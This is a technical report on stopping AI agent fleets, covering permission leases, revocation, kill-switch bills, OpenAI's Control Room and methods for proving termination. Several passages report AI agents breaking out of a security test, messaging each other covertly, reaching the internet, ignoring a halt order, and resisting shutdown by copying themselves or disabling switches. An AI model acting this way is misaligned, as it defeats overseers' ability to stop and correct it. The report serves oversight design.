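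While some servers use the old configuration and others the transitional one, every decision needs a majority of the three servers in the old configuration. Any two such majorities share a server, which votes only once in each election, so no election can produce two leaders. Later, while some servers use the transitional configuration and others the new one, every decision needs a majority of the five servers in the new configuration, and the same argument applies. Servers using the old configuration and servers using the new one can therefore never make decisions independently of each other.

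Each configuration takes one round trip of messages, so the change takes about 200 milliseconds in the example network. New servers must first copy the existing records, which can take much longer, but they don't vote until they have caught up. The change can go ahead if one of the three old servers is unreachable, but if two are, the group can't make any decisions until one returns.

A server that the operator has removed may not have received notice of its removal. When messages from the leader stop arriving, it treats the leader as failed and starts an election. The other servers ignore its request for votes as long as they have recently received messages from the leader. As with version numbers, the protection depends on the machines that receive the request.

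Joint consensus lets work continue during a change because a decision can satisfy both the old and new majorities. No payment can satisfy both the old and new roles of A and B, so the method is better suited to changing the group of controllers than to swapping the roles of A and B.

### A pause between versions

If permissions carry start and end times, the operator can replace them without waiting for any confirmation. In the example fleet, the controller stops renewing version 1, whose last leases expire within 30 seconds. It then sends version 2, which becomes valid 5.05 seconds after the last version 1 lease expires. This gap covers the longest action and the largest difference between two clocks. Approvals must expire with version 1, for the same reason as before.

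An agent that hasn't received version 2 when version 1 expires has no permissions. It can't create a dangerous mixture, but it stays idle until version 2 arrives.

The table compares the four methods in the example fleet, with 30-second leases.

| Method | New rules apply within | Work stops for | If a machine is unreachable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version numbers on each payment | 0.15 seconds, for new payments | No time | The old rules stay in force |
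| Intermediate stage | 5.15 seconds | About 5.1 seconds | The controller waits about 35 seconds |
| Joint consensus, for controllers | 0.2 seconds | No time | The change continues if majorities of both groups remain |
| Timed pause | 35.05 seconds | At least 5.05 seconds | The machine has no permission until version 2 arrives |

### Confirmation from the wrong machine

Version numbers and the intermediate stage both rely on confirmations, which must come from the component that enforces the rules. In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) tested what happens when confirmations come from a component earlier in the chain. A server sent revocations to two receivers, each of which passed them on to four gateways that controlled agents' access to tools. The researchers then cut the link between one receiver and its gateways.

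Both receivers acknowledged and stored every revocation, so the sender recorded each delivery as successful. But the four cut-off gateways kept accepting calls under the revoked permission. They let through 112 of 225 calls in each of 30 trials, and all 112 changed files or a database. A repeat on a second set of machines gave the same result. About half the calls got through because the researchers had assigned half the gateways to the affected receiver, so the share is not an estimate of how often such failures happen.

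Liu and colleagues also tested an agent that chose its own next steps, built on GPT-4.1 mini, an older OpenAI model. When the gateways had enforced the revocation, the agent made 31 further calls across 20 runs, and the gateways refused them all. When a gateway had not enforced it, the agent made 344 further calls, which caused 145 changes. Retrying would not have helped, because the sender had already counted the message as delivered. In the payment swap, the controller should therefore wait for confirmation from the approval and payment services, not from a relay.

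### Permissions that agents pass on

An agent that starts sub-agents usually gives them some of its own permissions. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) sets out conditions for doing this safely. A sub-agent's permissions may not allow more actions, cover more data or last longer than its parent's, and the sub-agents' combined budgets may not exceed the parent's remaining budget.

The permission should also carry the version number of its source. Suppose A gives a sub-agent the right to approve small payments under version 1. Without a version number on that permission, the approval service cannot determine that it should end when version 1 ends. The sub-agent could then keep approving payments that A now executes.

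A service can check a passed-on permission by following the chain back to the original grant. According to *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026), this lets an operator revoke any permission along with those passed on from it, but longer chains take longer to check. *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration* (2026) measured about 14 milliseconds for each extra level, and less than 80 milliseconds in total for three levels. That is tolerable for payments. However, the test checked signatures, scope and dates, and asking each issuer for fresh revocation information would add more delay.

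Heartbeats avoid those requests. Deochake tested them on 49 agents in four levels, from one root agent down to 30 sub-workers. After the root stopped, the other 48 agents all lost access within 16 seconds, which was under the calculated limit of 20 seconds, and the lowest level took no longer than the others. Because access ends by default, this also works for sub-agents that the operator doesn't know about. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that such sub-agents may keep running unseen after their supervisor has stopped.

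A fast agent can still do a lot within a time limit. An agent that makes 25 payments a second can make 750 during a 30-second lease. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) proposes permissions that each allow a fixed number of actions, after which the agent must ask for a new one. In a simulation with 100 actions per time step, an agent took 6,000 unauthorised actions before a 60-step lease expired, and 500 before a revocation message arrived after 5 steps. With a limit of 50 actions, it took 50, and a faster agent could not have taken more.

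The limit applies to each permission separately. If A could give ten sub-agents 50 actions each, they could take 500 in total, so sub-agents need to share their parent's budget. A limit on actions, like a chip licence that counts operations, sets no deadline, so each permission also needs an expiry time.

### Sub-agents with more than one source of authority

A sub-agent may work for several parent agents. Suppose the sales and finance departments each have an agent that uses the same currency-conversion agent, and the operator revokes the sales agent's right to use it. *VERA* (2026) shows that cancelling everything below the sales agent also shuts down the currency-conversion agent, which finance is still allowed to use, and that cancelling only within one organisation misses sub-agents that run elsewhere. VERA instead withdraws authority only from agents that no other valid chain of permissions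 reaches.

Finding those agents is the same problem as finding unused objects in memory. One chain whose links are all current is enough to show that the converter still has authority, but somebody must know every chain to show that it has none, and by the CALM theorem that requires coordination. An operator can avoid the search by making each agent present a current chain whenever it acts, and refusing any agent that cannot.

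The converter may still hold unfinished jobs from sales, and it must not complete them on finance's authority just because that authority is still valid. Zhu and Wang therefore require a separate decision before a job can move from one source of authority to another. The new source must be valid without the revoked one and must authorise exactly the work that remains. The system then switches the job in a single step and issues a single-use receipt. Sub-agents working on the job do not inherit the new authority automatically, so they must be included in the same switch or obtain their own receipts.

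## How current AI shutdown plans fare against these limits

Leases and permission versions help an operator who already wants to be able to stop a fleet. In 2026, several US lawmakers proposed requiring large AI companies to have that ability, usually calling it a kill switch. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes kill switches as systems that let an organisation quickly shut down processes it believes are causing harm. Refineries and chemical plants already use them widely. Some of the US proposals would also let government officials order an AI company to use its switch.

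### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the US House in July 2026. The bill would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to stop a system from producing output, cut off users' access to it, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to do any of these. A company that disobeyed could face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

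The bill requires what this report calls a deadline stop, but it sets no deadline. A company must confirm "as soon as practicable" that it has carried out an order, which could mean within a minute or a week. An order could set a deadline, since the action must be proportionate to the "immediacy" of the incident. The voluntary shutdown standards that the department would have to publish within 180 days could also set one.

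The department would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing a system down, disabling one of its capabilities or restoring an earlier version. These are forms of re-scoping. A fleet running at half speed, for example, meets none of the four stop requirements because its agents are still working.

The bill covers a system only if its training used more than $100 million worth of computing and the company offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. If a bank runs the example fleet on another company's model, the order would therefore go to the model's provider, not the bank.

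An incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) suggests that this matters because a break-in can begin inside a company's own test, with an unreleased model. The department could adjust by rule which companies and systems the bill covers, but not the definition of an incident. In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

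### Other bills, California and the EU

CSET's guide also lists a Senate bill, S. 5417, among the proposals to require kill switches. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) describes two more House bills from September. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop standards for controlling agents. Representative Tom Kean Jr introduced the other, the AI Emergency Button Act.

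California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies in September to draft AI safety rules. The order revives a kill switch idea that he vetoed in 2024 (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026) lists a required emergency shutoff among the proposals under consideration, so the order does not itself oblige any company to build one. Jason Goldman, one of the four advisers, said part of their task is to find out whether "a model can be reliably shut down".

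Article 14 of the EU AI Act of 2024 requires the developer of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, to build it so that the person overseeing it can interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. The system must then halt in a safe state. The article sets no time limit, but requiring a safe state addresses the problem of work left half done, which a deadline alone would not. The requirement applies to each system separately, however. If the debiting and crediting agents were separate systems, both could halt safely and still leave the bank with unmatched credits.

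### What companies have built

OpenAI's published promises are more specific than the lawmakers'. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes a procedure the company announced in August for training runs and tests. Automated monitors should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they must pause the run.

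This rule makes pausing the default when people are in doubt, as a lease does for an agent. But in Fortune's account, staff carry out the pause, so if nobody reads the alert, the run continues unless a timer pauses it.

By November, OpenAI had automated part of the process. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every research task in which a model produces output, and halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), explains the steps:

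1. A monitoring model checks the reasoning and actions of the model in training. Depending on the risk, it raises an alert or pauses the job itself.
2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room.
3. When the job next asks for model output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission. If Control Room has marked the job as ended, the software refuses.

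The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache of earlier permissions, which works much like a short lease. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until the system is restored.

The figure happens to be close to the example fleet's 35.05 seconds, but Control Room's limit applies to the last model output, while the fleet's applies to the end of the last action. A program that an agent started before the cut-off may still be running afterwards.

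Control Room's promise is a deadline stop. It also limits the gap between any two agents to 35 seconds, since none loses access before the decision and all have lost it 35 seconds later. That gap would be too long for the payment agents, because if the debiting agent lost access at once and the crediting agent 35 seconds later, the bank would have 875 unmatched credits. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI is working towards an immediate stop. Checking with Control Room before every request would come close to an immediate stop, but with the same loss of reliability as He and Yu's broker.

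Security companies have also begun to offer kill switches. CrowdStrike (2026) advertises one that gives "quick control over AI model access" and lays the foundation for coordinated containment of agents across its products. The promise of "quick" control doesn't set a deadline, and the kill switch doesn't yet provide a joint stop.

| Plan | Status | Closest stop requirement |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | In a House committee in late November 2026 | Deadline stop, with no stated deadline |
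| California's emergency shutoff | Under consideration | Not yet specified |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Adopted in 2024 | Stop of one system in a safe state, with no stated deadline |
| OpenAI's alert procedure | Announced in August 2026 | Deadline for the decision, not for the stop itself |
| OpenAI's Control Room | In use for frontier research | Deadline stop of 35 seconds, for model output |
| CrowdStrike's kill switch | Introduced in November 2026 | "Quick" loss of model access |

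None of the plans in the table promises a simultaneous stop, so the impossibility theorems do not show that any of them must fail.

### Who has to act

Feldgoise and colleagues sort kill switches by level, from chips and data centres to software and networks. At each level, the "intervention owner" is whoever has technical control of the switch, which need not be the company that developed or owns the AI system. The switches can be narrow or broad. For example, a network operator can block one address or many, and a data centre operator can disconnect one chip or the whole site.

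Suppose a bank runs the example fleet on rented machines, using a model that an AI company provides over the network. Four parties could then each stop something.

| Enforcement point | Who controls it | What it stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model service | AI company | New model output | Programs that agents have already started |
| Host machines | Cloud company | Everything running on those machines | Requests that other services have accepted |
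| Network gateway | Network operator | Contact with outside services | Work on the host machines |
| Payment service | Bank | Payments | Everything else |

If the agents are making wrong payments, the bank can solve the problem alone while the rest of the fleet's work goes on, but closing the payment service does nothing if the agents are breaking into other companies' computers.

Feldgoise and colleagues advise finding the least disruptive switch, or combination of switches, that will halt the incident. Someone must first work out where the incident comes from, who owns the right switch and how to reach that owner. If an operator leaves these questions until an emergency, answering them adds to the time it takes to decide. Ownership can be unclear even inside one company. TechTarget reports that the recent push for kill switches raises the question of who controls AI embedded in business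 software, and that some customers now ask suppliers to include kill switches in contracts.

### Stopping agents without their cooperation

None of the four switches requires an agent to receive, understand or obey an order. If the model service rejects a request, the agent gets no output, whatever its local history contains. The model that acknowledged a halt order but carried on in Munirathinam's tests could not have continued without a model service.

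A single enforcement point can stop agents' actions at the same instant, which orders to the agents cannot do. Suppose the debiting and crediting agents can move money only through one payment service. When the service stops accepting requests, debits and credits end simultaneously, even though neither agent has learned of the shutdown. This doesn't contradict Halpern and Moses, because only the service has to act, and for a group of one, common knowledge is the same as knowledge. The service can also ensure that every debit has a matching credit, which is better still, by refusing all debits after transfer 1,010 and accepting credits through that transfer.

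The drawback is that this design depends on one component. If the service fails, all payments stop, and if an agent can move money another way, the guarantee no longer holds.

An enforcement point can also act only on its own history. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month.

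OpenAI's monitoring of its customers' agents has a similar limit. *Misalignment monitoring*, OpenAI's guide for developers, explains that automatic stopping depends on how a customer's program preserves the conversation between requests. With some methods, OpenAI can recognise the next request as part of the same conversation and block it. With others, it monitors the requests and can send an alert, but does not stop the conversation automatically. The system does not cover requests made through the Chat Completions interface, though other safety checks apply to them. If a service cannot tell whether a request continues a flagged conversation or starts a new one, it has to allow both kinds of request or block both.

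### When several enforcement points must act together

A large fleet may need more than one gateway, which the operator then has to coordinate. Suppose the example fleet's 10,000 agents reach the model through five gateways, and the network loses 1% of messages as before. One round of orders reaches all five gateways 95% of the time, whereas one round sent to the agents practically never reaches all 10,000. After four rounds, the chance that some gateway has missed every copy is about one in 20 million.

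Halpern and Moses's theorem about lost messages applies even to two gateways, so the five gateways, like 10,000 agents, cannot guarantee that they will close at the same instant. But the gateways are much easier to manage. They run fixed code, so they can use the protocols for crashed machines, and the operator can afford a satellite clock and a second network connection for each. If the network fails completely, staff can telephone the five sites.

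Gateways that belong to different companies raise a harder problem, because each owner may weigh whether to act. A cloud company that disconnects a customer may lose money and face a lawsuit. If the agents then move to a competitor's machines, disconnecting them has achieved nothing, so the company has a reason to wait until it expects the others to act. Players in the electronic mail game are in the same position, and the remedy is also the same. If a contract or law makes the cut-off unconditional, no company has to guess what the others will do. The AI Kill Switch Act would do this only in part, since its orders go to the AI company concerned and not to a cloud company or bank outside the bill's definitions.

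Feldgoise and colleagues expect coordination to matter most when an agent has left its environment without the operator's knowledge. Blocking a misused commercial model may require restricting access in only one place, but stopping an escaped agent may require using several broad switches that belong to different owners.

### A time budget for the example fleet

The table shows how much the timing of the stop order matters in a real emergency by applying OpenAI's two 30-minute limits to the example fleet, with 30-second leases.

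| Stage | Longest time |
|---|---|
| From the monitor's first detection to the alert | 30 minutes |
| Staff decide whether the alert is false | 30 minutes |
| The stop order arrives | 0.05 seconds |
| The lease expires, if the order is lost | 30.05 seconds |
| The action under way ends | 5 seconds |

An agent that receives the order stops within an hour and 5.05 seconds of the first detection. If the order is lost, the agent stops when its lease expires, within an hour and 35.05 seconds of the first detection. People and monitors account for about 99% of the time in either case.

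The half hour for the decision is 36,000 times as long as the 50-millisecond difference between the fleet's clocks. An agent that makes 25 payments a second makes 45,000 in that half hour, compared with one or two in 50 milliseconds. Shortening the decision by a minute would save over 1,200 times as much time as getting the clocks to agree to within 1 millisecond, which would save 49 milliseconds.

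The table leaves out the time before a monitor detects anything, and that time has no upper limit. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during a test. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI dates the first unexpected activity to May, about two months before the break-in and the company's response.

Faster detection requires more computing. OpenAI estimates that its safety monitoring adds about 20% to its compute use (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). At that rate, monitoring the example fleet would take as much computing as running another 2,000 agents. Monitors can also miss problems, because OpenAI's monitors read the models' written reasoning, and Fortune cites research, including some from Anthropic, which found that this reasoning does not always reflect a model's real motives. OpenAI's chief scientist,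 Jakub Pachocki, said the company had designed its training to reduce the risk that models learn to hide their intentions in their reasoning.

The quickest way to shorten the decision is to pause first and investigate afterwards. OpenAI uses a monitor of this kind for long-running sessions. It can pause a session and alert the user, who may let the model continue if the alarm was false. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often alarms are real. Let p be the probability that an alarm is real, H the harm that the agents would do during the investigation, and C the cost of pausing them for that time without need. Pausing first is better if pH is greater than (1 − p)C, that is, if

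p > C/(H + C).

If the harm from waiting, H, would be 99 times the loss from a needless pause, pausing first is better on average when more than one alarm in 100 is real. For a fleet that searches for proofs, H may be close to zero, so the staff can take half an hour to check the alarm before deciding whether to pause.

An automatic pause takes 35.05 seconds after detection for leases to expire and unfinished actions to end, or 5.05 seconds if the order arrives. The difference between the clocks is at most 1% of either total, so an operator in a hurry gains more from shortening leases and actions than from synchronizing clocks more closely. Linked agents such as the payment pair are an exception, because they need a common stopping point in their list of transfers however quickly the decision comes.

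### Agents that no switch reaches

The time budget applies only to agents that the operator can reach or whose leases the operator controls. An agent missing from the controller's list never receives a stop order, no matter how many copies the controller sends. If monitoring covers 99% of the example fleet, it leaves out 100 agents, as many as one round of orders misses on average.

Coverage is incomplete even at OpenAI, which has invested heavily in it. The company now monitors its models in most internal and external uses, including all internal uses that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). Control Room covers all research on frontier models, and OpenAI is still extending it to other research. The gaps may be larger across the wider economy. Representative Josh Gottheimer, who supports the Stop Rogue AI Act, complained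 in a statement quoted by McEachran that agents are "running loose in our networks, and nobody can see them".

Leases stop an unknown agent only if it needs something the operator controls. For example, an unlisted sub-agent that calls the operator's model service loses access along with the other agents when the operator closes the service. An agent that runs a copied model on someone else's machines needs no renewal. Only the owners of those machines, or of the networks and services it uses, can stop it, unless the chips themselves require licences.

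### Critics and defenders of kill switches

Critics doubt that a kill switch would work on the AI systems that most need one. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* raises the objection that capable models can anticipate a shutdown and resist it. They can copy themselves across the internet, hide their motives or disable the switch, and models have already tried all three. Smith (2026), in *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, says the kill switch is no longer viable and argues for containment instead. McEachran warns that even a successful shutdown could disrupt organisations around the world that rely on the same model, and advises them to plan for it.

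Defending the bill, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Roll Call that no law guarantees that the companies with the most powerful models can shut them down. Moran presented the bill as compatible with further AI progress as long as humans keep the ability to control AI. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation compared that ability to a foot ready at the brake. The bill would also count sabotaging a shutdown instruction or concealing an action from a monitor as an incident, which would be grounds for intervention.

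The argument that agents may resist shutdown is strong against a switch inside the agent's own software. It is weaker against an enforcement point that the agent cannot alter, because an agent that resists losing its model service still loses it. Hidden motives are a more serious problem because they delay detection, which already takes longer than any other step in a shutdown. Copying is the most serious problem, because a copy of an agent can run where none of the operator's switches can reach it.

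That last point favours using containment alongside a switch, not instead of one. Containment keeps agents on machines where the switch works, and the switch limits the damage if containment starts to fail. EconoTimes reports that the July incident showed isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models. OpenAI now combines the two. It trains its models without internet access and stops work automatically if monitoring finds that a model has reached the internet, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

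The suspension of Anthropic's models in June lends some support to the worry about disruption, because an order aimed at foreign nationals cut off everybody. The AI Kill Switch Act partly addresses this worry. It would require the department to consider the risk to critical infrastructure, and its graduated measures include moving essential work to a backup system. But a mistaken shutdown could still last a week before the department had to answer an appeal. A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider an order, and the department would have another five days to reply, with the order in force throughout. If the department didn't reply, the company would have to go to court.

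## Proving that a fleet has stopped: evidence and audit claims

An operator who shuts down a fleet may later have to show that it stopped. The AI Kill Switch Act would require a company to confirm that it has carried out an order, and Feldgoise and colleagues list verification among the questions that anyone ordering a shutdown may need to answer. The evidence must come from thousands of machines that the operator cannot observe directly, some of which may no longer respond.

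### Silence and acknowledgements

If the controller sends the stop order and gets no reply from agent 1, the agent may have stopped, it may be slow, or it may have lost its connection while it carries on making payments. When delays have no limit, a crashed machine looks the same as a slow one. *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (Chandra and Toueg, 1996) therefore studies failure detectors that can make mistakes. Each machine keeps a list of the machines it currently suspects of having crashed. A dashboard that labels silent agents "stopped" presents such a suspicion as fact.

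If delays have a limit, silence can be informative. Gonczarowski explains that a receiver can be sure nobody sent it a message at a given time only after the longest possible delivery time has passed. Suppose each agent on the lossless network sends a heartbeat at every full second on its own clock. If agent 1 sends its 14:00:00 heartbeat, it arrives by 14:00:00.1 on the controller's clock, because the clock difference and the delivery can each add as much as 50 milliseconds. If the heartbeat hasn't arrived by then, the controller knows that agent 1 did not send it. But the agent may still be running, because the program that sends its heartbeats could have crashed by itself.

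An acknowledgement is weak evidence that an agent has stopped, because the agent can send it before stopping. An agent that acknowledges the order on arrival may need another 5 seconds to finish its current action. It could instead send a report as its last action, but the controller would have to assume that it did nothing afterward. The agent's host machine provides better evidence, because it can check that the agent's process has ended and then report it.

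The word "finished" in an agent's own log may not mean that everything the agent started has stopped. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) examined how 17 widely used agent frameworks decide whether an agent should continue, and found that many of these decisions depend on the model's own output. OpenAI's Agents SDK, for example, treats a response as final if it has the right type and requests no tools. Such a response ends the agent's loop, but a program that the agent launched earlier may still be running.

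### Evidence travels along message chains

In *How Processes Learn* (1985), Chandy and Misra showed how one machine can learn about another when machines have no clocks and messages can take any length of time. Under these conditions, a controller can learn that agent 1 has stopped only if a chain of messages reaches it from agent 1, starting no earlier than the stop. Without such a chain, agent 1 could have carried on working and the controller would have the same history.

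For an auditor to know that the controller knows about the stop, the news must go from the agent to the controller and then to the auditor, though it may pass through other machines along the way. A statement that the controller signed before the agent's report arrived proves nothing about the stop, even if the auditor reads it a week later.

Chandy and Misra also show that the controller cannot track exactly whether an agent is running. When an agent stops, only its own history changes. The controller's history is the same just before and just after the stop, so it cannot go from knowing that the agent is running to knowing that it has stopped. A status page that is never wrong must therefore show "unknown" at the moment an agent stops.

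Once the controller knows that agent 1 has stopped, it continues to know this until it sends a message. If the agent could restart without hearing from the controller, the controller could not rule out that it already had. A report that the agent stopped at 14:00 therefore proves that it is still stopped at 14:10 only if nothing but the controller can restart it.

Chandy and Misra note that most of their results no longer hold once a model includes time. *Causality, Knowledge and Coordination in Distributed Systems* extends the idea of a message chain to networks with clocks and limits on delays, where a machine can also learn from the passing of a deadline. The controller can therefore know, 35.05 seconds after it stops issuing leases, that agents have stopped, even if it hears from none of them. An auditor who relies on this reasoning needs evidence for its assumptions, such as records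 of the clocks' accuracy and tests showing that agents without a lease cannot act.

### Why "all idle" is not enough

Asking each agent in turn whether it is idle does not prove that the fleet has stopped, even if every answer is true. Suppose agents 1 and 2 pass a single job back and forth. A controller asks agent 2 while agent 1 has the job, and agent 2 correctly answers "idle". Agent 1 then passes the job to agent 2. When the controller asks agent 1 a moment later, it also correctly answers "idle", although the job is still unfinished.

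Computer scientists therefore define termination more strictly. *Termination Detection in an Asynchronous Distributed System with Crash-Recovery Failures* (Freiling, Majuntke and Mittal, 2006) defines a system without failures as terminated when every machine is passive and no messages are in transit. A passive machine can become active again only when a message arrives.

*VERDICT* (2026), a system in which several agents check computer programs for errors, uses a similar rule. It can stop when the pool of pending events is empty and every agent is idle or has used up its budget. One program, the orchestrator, tracks both the agents and the events. A fleet on separate machines needs to establish these conditions through messages.

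### Detecting termination in a tree of agents

Dijkstra and Scholten, in *Termination detection for diffusing computations* (1980), solved this problem for work that starts at one machine and spreads to others. Their method adds a second kind of message, called a signal, which travels in the opposite direction to the work. In a fleet, it would work like this:

1. Each agent counts the work messages it has sent for which it has not yet received a signal.
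2. When an agent with no work receives a message, the sender becomes its parent.
3. The agent owes one signal for every message it receives. It can send most of them at any time, but it sends the one it owes its parent last.
4. It signals its parent only when it has finished its work and its own count is zero.

Suppose the controller gives a task to agent 1, which passes parts of it to agents 2 and 3. Agent 2 then starts a sub-agent, agent 4. The table shows how many signals each agent is waiting for.

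| Event | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 sends tasks to agents 2 and 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 2 sends a task to agent 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 3 finishes and signals agent 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 4 sends agent 3 a new job, and all four are idle | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent 3 does the job and signals agent 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 4 signals agent 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
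| Agent 2 signals agent 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 1 signals the controller | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the fourth row, every agent would tell the controller that it is idle, although a job is on its way to agent 3. With Dijkstra and Scholten's method, the controller does not wrongly conclude that the fleet has stopped, because agent 4 is still waiting for a signal. Until that signal arrives, agent 4 cannot signal agent 2, so agent 2 cannot signal agent 1, and the controller receives no signal until the job is done.

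Agent 1 never sends the controller its final signal before the fleet has stopped. An agent is engaged from the moment it acquires a parent until it signals that parent. An engaged agent's parent is still waiting for that signal, so the parent must be engaged too. The parent also became engaged before its child, so the links from child to parent cannot form a circle and must all lead through agent 1 to the controller. When agent 1 signals the controller, it is no longer engaged, so no other agent can be. No work message can be in transit either, because its sender would still be waiting for a signal and would therefore be engaged.

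The method needs one signal for every work message, so it would have needed 2.7 million signals for the 2.7 million messages that OpenAI's mathematics agents exchanged. Chandy and Misra prove that no method can do better in general. An agent that has finished its part often cannot tell whether the others have finished, so it must sometimes send a signal that turns out to be unnecessary.

If the network loses a message or signal, or an agent crashes before it signals, some count never returns to zero and the controller waits forever. The operator then lacks proof that the fleet has stopped, but does not receive a false report that it has. During a shutdown, agents that refuse new jobs must still send signals for them, or the controller will never receive the final signal.

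### Snapshots

Dijkstra and Scholten's method has to run from the beginning of the work. An operator who wants to check a fleet that is already running can use a snapshot instead. In *Distributed Snapshots* (1985), Chandy and Lamport compare the task to photographing a sky full of migrating birds, too wide for one picture. Several photographers each photograph part of the sky at slightly different times, and their pictures must still fit together.

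Their method uses special messages called markers. It assumes that each channel, the connection from one agent to another, delivers every message in the order in which the agent sent it.

1. One agent records its own state. It then sends a marker along each of its outgoing channels before it sends anything else.
2. When an agent receives its first marker, it records its own state, records the channel the marker came through as empty, and sends out markers in the same way.
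3. On every other incoming channel, an agent records the messages that arrive after it recorded its own state and before the marker.
4. The controller collects all the records.

In the example with one job, suppose agent 2 starts the snapshot while agent 1 has the job. Agent 2 records that it is idle and sends a marker. If agent 1 still has the job when the marker arrives, it records that it is busy. If agent 1 has already sent the job to agent 2, the job arrives before agent 1's marker, so agent 2 records it as a message in transit. Either way, the job appears in the snapshot.

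The state that a snapshot records may never have existed at any one instant, but Chandy and Lamport prove that the system could have passed through it between its actual states at the start and end of the snapshot. That is enough to check what they call a stable property, which stays true once it becomes true. If a snapshot that runs from 14:00:00 to 14:00:01 shows that all work has ended, all work had ended by 14:00:01. If it shows unfinished work, some work was unfinished at 14:00:00 but may have ended since.

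If all 10,000 agents can message one another directly, a snapshot takes almost 100 million markers. If they communicate only through the controller, the snapshot takes 20,000. On a network that loses messages, the agents must number their messages and resend any that are lost to meet the assumption about delivery.

Detecting that a fleet has stopped is an example of what Halpern and Moses call fact discovery, because it turns distributed knowledge into something that one member of the fleet knows. Such detection is easy to get wrong, and Chandy and Lamport cite earlier researchers who found that many published methods for detecting termination and deadlock were incorrect or impractical.

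### Work that starts again

A snapshot can prove that a fleet has stopped only if "stopped" is a stable property, and in many fleets it is not. A timer can start a job later without any message arriving, and a service can take a job from a queue after the agent that queued it has stopped. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, adds that stopping an agent can start new work if another program is set to begin a task when it no longer receives the agent's regular signal. The operator must disable that task before stopping the agent.

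Proving that a fleet has stopped is harder when a machine has crashed. Suppose agent 4's machine crashes in the middle of a task. The fleet has stopped if the machine never restarts, but not if it restarts tomorrow and resumes the saved task. The controller's history today is the same in both cases. A detector that waits for the machine may wait forever, and one that doesn't wait may report too early that the fleet has stopped. Freiling and colleagues prove that no detector can solve this problem unless it can predict future crashes and restarts.

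In a weaker form of detection, a detector may announce that the fleet has stopped and later withdraw the announcement, but only a finite number of times. This works if every machine eventually either stays up or stays down, but it is impossible if even one machine keeps crashing and restarting forever. An auditor who relied on such a detector would have to call the conclusion provisional.

Leases can avoid the problem if every service checks them. The impossibility proof depends on the restarted machine being able to continue its task. If agent 4's lease has expired, the payment service rejects its requests, so the controller can be sure that the agent will make no more payments, whether or not its machine returns. The agent may still compute something on its own machine, so the operator can't claim that nothing will run there.

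During the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, unwanted activity by AI agents stopped only briefly. Agents in a security test had taken control of a software package service and used it to leave messages for one another. According to OpenAI, the company took the service offline on 5 July and revoked the agents' credentials. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day other agents had found a new way to exchange messages through the rebuilt service and had reached the internet. A statement on 6 July that the unwanted activity had stopped would probably have been true, but would not have shown that the activity could not start again.

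Before an operator can say that a stop will last, someone must check what could restart the agents or start new ones. Lu proposes an independent verifier for this, whose criteria and records the agents and shutdown software cannot change. The verifier looks for running processes and pending tasks, confirms that the agents' access has ended, and records anything it could not resolve. Its findings cover only the conditions it checked, and it must check again after any relevant change to the system. In an emergency, the verifier should examine what remains after the shutdown rather than delay the shutdown.

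### Which agents does "all agents" include?

Every proof so far assumes that the operator has a complete inventory of running agents. If the inventory lists only 9,990 of 10,000 running agents, even a perfect snapshot of the listed agents provides no evidence about the other ten. If a fault leaves the inventory empty, a program that checks whether every listed agent has stopped will report success, because it finds no listed agent still running.

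Logicians distinguish between a group given by a list and a group given by a description. *Common Knowledge of Abstract Groups* (2022) notes that a list suits controlled settings where everyone knows the participants in advance. A group described as "the agents that are running now" can have different members at different points. Alpturer and colleagues define knowledge for one such group, the agents that have not crashed. Everyone in the group N knows a fact at a point if each agent that belongs to N at that point knows it. Common knowledge in N keeps its usual definition, but with membership determined separately at each point.

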